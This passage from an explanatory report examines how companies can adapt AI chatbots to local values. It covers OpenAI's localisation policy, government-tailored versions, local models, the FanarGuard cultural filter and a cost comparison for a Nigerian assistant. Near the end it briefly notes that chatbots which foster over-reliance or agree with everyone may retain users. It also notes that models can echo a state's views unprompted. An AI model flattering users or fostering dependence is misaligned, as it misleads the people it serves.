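| Moderation | The model decides what counts as offensive | A preacher's post condemns homosexuality |
| Simulated market research | The model's errors look like customers' opinions | A bank asks a model how villagers feel about interest |
| Code | Hardly at all | A database allows only one spouse per customer |

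Hiring and moderation deserve the most care, because the people affected may never see the model's answer and can't dispute it. Khan and colleagues found that a model's preferences in hiring can also change with details as small as the number of points on the rating scale. Market researchers risk relying on a simulated public that has the right average opinion but far too little disagreement.

A company should find out how often its own customers ask questions whose answers depend on values. It could use the method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), in which 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories after a program on their own devices had removed names and contact details. A few hundred consenting customers would be enough for a rough estimate. The study recruited participants from an online platform for paid tasks, so they probably use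 computers more than most people in their countries, and the company would do better to invite a random sample of its customers.

If many customers ask for advice, the company should test its chatbot's advice directly. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", and compared the replies with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. On its scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the Nigerian public scores 1.94, the lowest of the ten, and the American public scores 3.52. But the Japanese public scores 4.07, although psychologists usually describe Japan as more collectivist than the United States. The company should therefore choose survey questions close to the advice its customers want rather than rely on a broad label such as "individualism".

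### What global developers will change

Under the policy OpenAI set out in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), a localised version of ChatGPT may use a different language or tone but may not change the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must say what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

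The policy is clearer about facts than about opinions. It says AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values" but doesn't explain what that means for questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether divorce is wrong.

OpenAI's promise not to change the substance or balance of facts may not cover a version made for a government's own use either. The promise appears in a list of commitments for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's strictest rules, such as the one against helping with persecution or mass surveillance, are separate and apply to all uses of its models.

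This matters because governments are already customers. On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was preparing a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, with notices when local law blocks an answer.

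### Laws, values and the state's wishes

A company may have to meet a government's demands whatever the public thinks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In Nigeria, the law that bans same-sex marriage also makes supporting gay organisations punishable by up to ten years in prison. A company operating there needs legal advice on what its assistant may say about such organisations, even if its tests show that customers would accept a more open reply.

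A government may misrepresent its own wishes as its people's values. Nobody can check a claim about public opinion such as "Our citizens don't want a chatbot that criticises the king" where people are afraid to answer honestly. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey did not include the Emirates. A model can also reproduce a state's views without anyone asking for it, as Waight and colleagues showed with articles from the Chinese press.

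A company can reduce this risk by treating legal demands and cultural fit as separate matters. When a law requires the assistant to withhold an answer, the company can comply and tell users that the law is the reason. When a ministry requests any other change in the name of national values, the company can ask for survey evidence and check whether the change would hide information that a minority needs. A ministry might be able to produce such evidence if it wants the assistant to treat elders with more respect, but probably not if it wants the assistant to stop discussing corruption.

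Some governments will insist anyway, and a small local firm has less power to refuse than OpenAI does. Albergotti raises the possibility that users will then switch to open models that they can run without restrictions.

### Local models

Many governments and companies have built models for their own languages. Jais comes from the United Arab Emirates and Fanar from Qatar. The company Sarvam builds models for Indian languages, and SEA-LION, from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, covers Southeast Asian languages. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, supports five African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. In September 2025 Nigeria's government launched N-ATLaS, an open model for English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

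A model from a local developer won't necessarily match local opinion. Some of these models are adapted from foreign ones. For example, versions of SEA-LION build on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The few tests that compare local and global models with public opinion are discouraging. When asked for a prediction, GPT-5.4 came closer to Arab public opinion but Jais did not, and AceGPT matched Egyptians no better than GPT-3.5 did. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that models built for Indian languages matched Indian values no better than global models did.

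A company that buys a local model because it "shares our values" is relying on a claim that independent tests have so far not supported. The tests of Jais and AceGPT used simulated answers, and local models may do better when they give advice in their default voice. Local developers also have smaller budgets, so their models may do worse simply because they are less capable. Newer versions could be better on both counts.

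There are other good reasons to choose a local model. It may handle a language that global models handle badly, run on servers inside the country, and have a developer who is easier to reach when something goes wrong.

It is hard to find out how many people use local models. ChatGPT received 77% of the visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools in April 2025, and The Mainstream reports that OpenAI took more than 60% of India's in-app spending on generative AI. No comparable figures seem to exist for Jais, Fanar or N-ATLaS. Download counts would not show how many people use a model, since one company can download it once and serve a million customers with it.

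### Filters that check for cultural fit

A company can also keep a global model and check its replies before customers see them. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes such a filter, built in Qatar for Arabic and English. The filter scores each reply for safety and, separately, for how well it fits norms widely recognised in Arab societies. In the paper's example, a user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat. A reply that calls frog meat safe and a delicacy would pass an ordinary safety filter, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies.

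The researchers started from replies that users of Fanar, a chatbot built for Arabic speakers, had flagged as contrary to Arab norms. They grouped the complaints into topics such as gender roles, religion and politics. Language models then wrote questions on these topics and answered them, sometimes under instructions to follow Arab norms and sometimes Western ones. Four models rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the filter to predict the ratings. The full training set has more than 468,000 pairs of prompts and replies, including ordinary safety examples.

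On a test of over 1,000 prompts, FanarGuard's cultural scores differed from human ratings by 0.79 points on average, while the human raters differed from one another by 0.80. Models that received only written instructions for the same task were off by 0.91. FanarGuard was nearly as good as a much larger filter at recognising harmful replies, scoring 0.84 to the larger filter's 0.86 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

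This is an impressive result for a small filter, but it shows agreement with a group of raters, not with the Arab public. The raters often disagreed with each other, and an average difference of 0.8 on a five-point scale is large. The four models that rated the training answers came from China, the United States and Canada, so the filter learned Arab norms partly from foreign models' judgments. The researchers also kept only the lowest cultural rating for each answer, so a single strict judge could determine the score.

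Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately ignored differences between and within Arab countries. Egyptians' answers on divorce range from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", and a filter with one standard can't represent that range. It could also block a reply that an unhappy wife needs. But a company can choose how strict the filter is on each of the two scores, so it could have a person review replies with low cultural scores instead of blocking them.

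### Cheap models with downloadable weights

A company that wants to adapt a model itself needs one whose weights it can download, and the best of these are now Chinese. *An Open Door*, a paper from the American foreign-policy institute CSIS, says that training a large model is expensive but adapting an existing one is relatively cheap, and that Chinese models may cost less to use than Western ones. It also warns of dependence on Chinese technology and of possible surveillance. The paper is partly about America's rivalry with China, which may colour its comparison, since dependence on an American supplier has risks too.

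The surveillance risk depends on where the model runs. If a company sends customers' messages to a service in China, the operator can read them, but the company can keep them private by running the downloaded model on its own servers. It then has to pay for the servers and for engineers to maintain them, so a free model can cost more than a paid service when there are few users.

A company can't rely on a Chinese model to give more conservative answers, because the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested were also closer to American opinion. The company would still have to test the model on family and religion, and check separately how it handles politics.

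### A choice for the company in Nigeria

Suppose the company sells phone plans and wants to include a general assistant. It expects 200,000 regular users, each bringing in an extra $0.50 a month, or $12 over two years. It can use a global model with a carefully written system prompt, train an open model on ratings from Nigerian Muslims and Christians, or use a Nigerian model. All the amounts here are invented, and a real company should use its own.

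| | Global model with a careful prompt | Open model trained on Nigerian ratings | Nigerian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and testing | $30,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Running costs per month | $8,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Total over two years | $222,000 | $414,000 | $266,000 |
| Extra users needed to cover the higher cost | None | 16,000 | About 3,700 |

The last row is each option's extra cost divided by $12, ignoring the small cost of serving the additional users. The trained model costs $192,000 more than the global one, so to break even it has to attract or keep 16,000 more people for the full two years.

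Suppose 5% of users, or 10,000 people, ever ask the assistant about marriage, religion or sexuality. Even if all of them would leave because of the global model's answers but stay for the trained model's, the trained model would not pay for itself. To pay for itself, the Nigerian model would have to keep more than a third of those 10,000 people and be as good as the global one at everything else. If it lost 1% of all users because it was worse at homework or letters, it would need another 2,000 to make up for them.

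The result is very different for an app that offers only marriage advice, because all 200,000 users would ask questions on which values matter. The trained model would need to raise the number of users by 8%, which is a lot but possible. Revenue per user matters just as much. At $0.10 a month for each user, the trained model would need 80,000 extra users, and no plausible improvement in its opinions could attract that many.

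With these assumptions, the phone company should start with the global model and a prompt that describes Nigeria, its laws and its range of opinion. It should then run an experiment that researchers have not yet run, assigning new users at random to this prompt or a plain one and comparing how many return the following month. If 40% normally return, the company needs nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. Its 200,000 users are enough for this, and the main work is writing the second prompt.

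The company should not measure only how many users return. The health workers in India most liked the chatbot that made them rely on it too much, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone might also retain many users. The company should also have Muslim and Christian readers compare replies from both groups, and check that a woman who describes violence gets equally protective advice from either prompt.

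A company with a chatbot in Nigeria should look at the results for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English separately. If Hausa speakers leave much sooner than the others, the cause could be poor Hausa or opinions that are unwelcome to these users, most of whom are Muslim. Native speakers should be able to tell which by reading a sample of the replies. If the problem is the language, a Nigerian model might be worth its extra cost.
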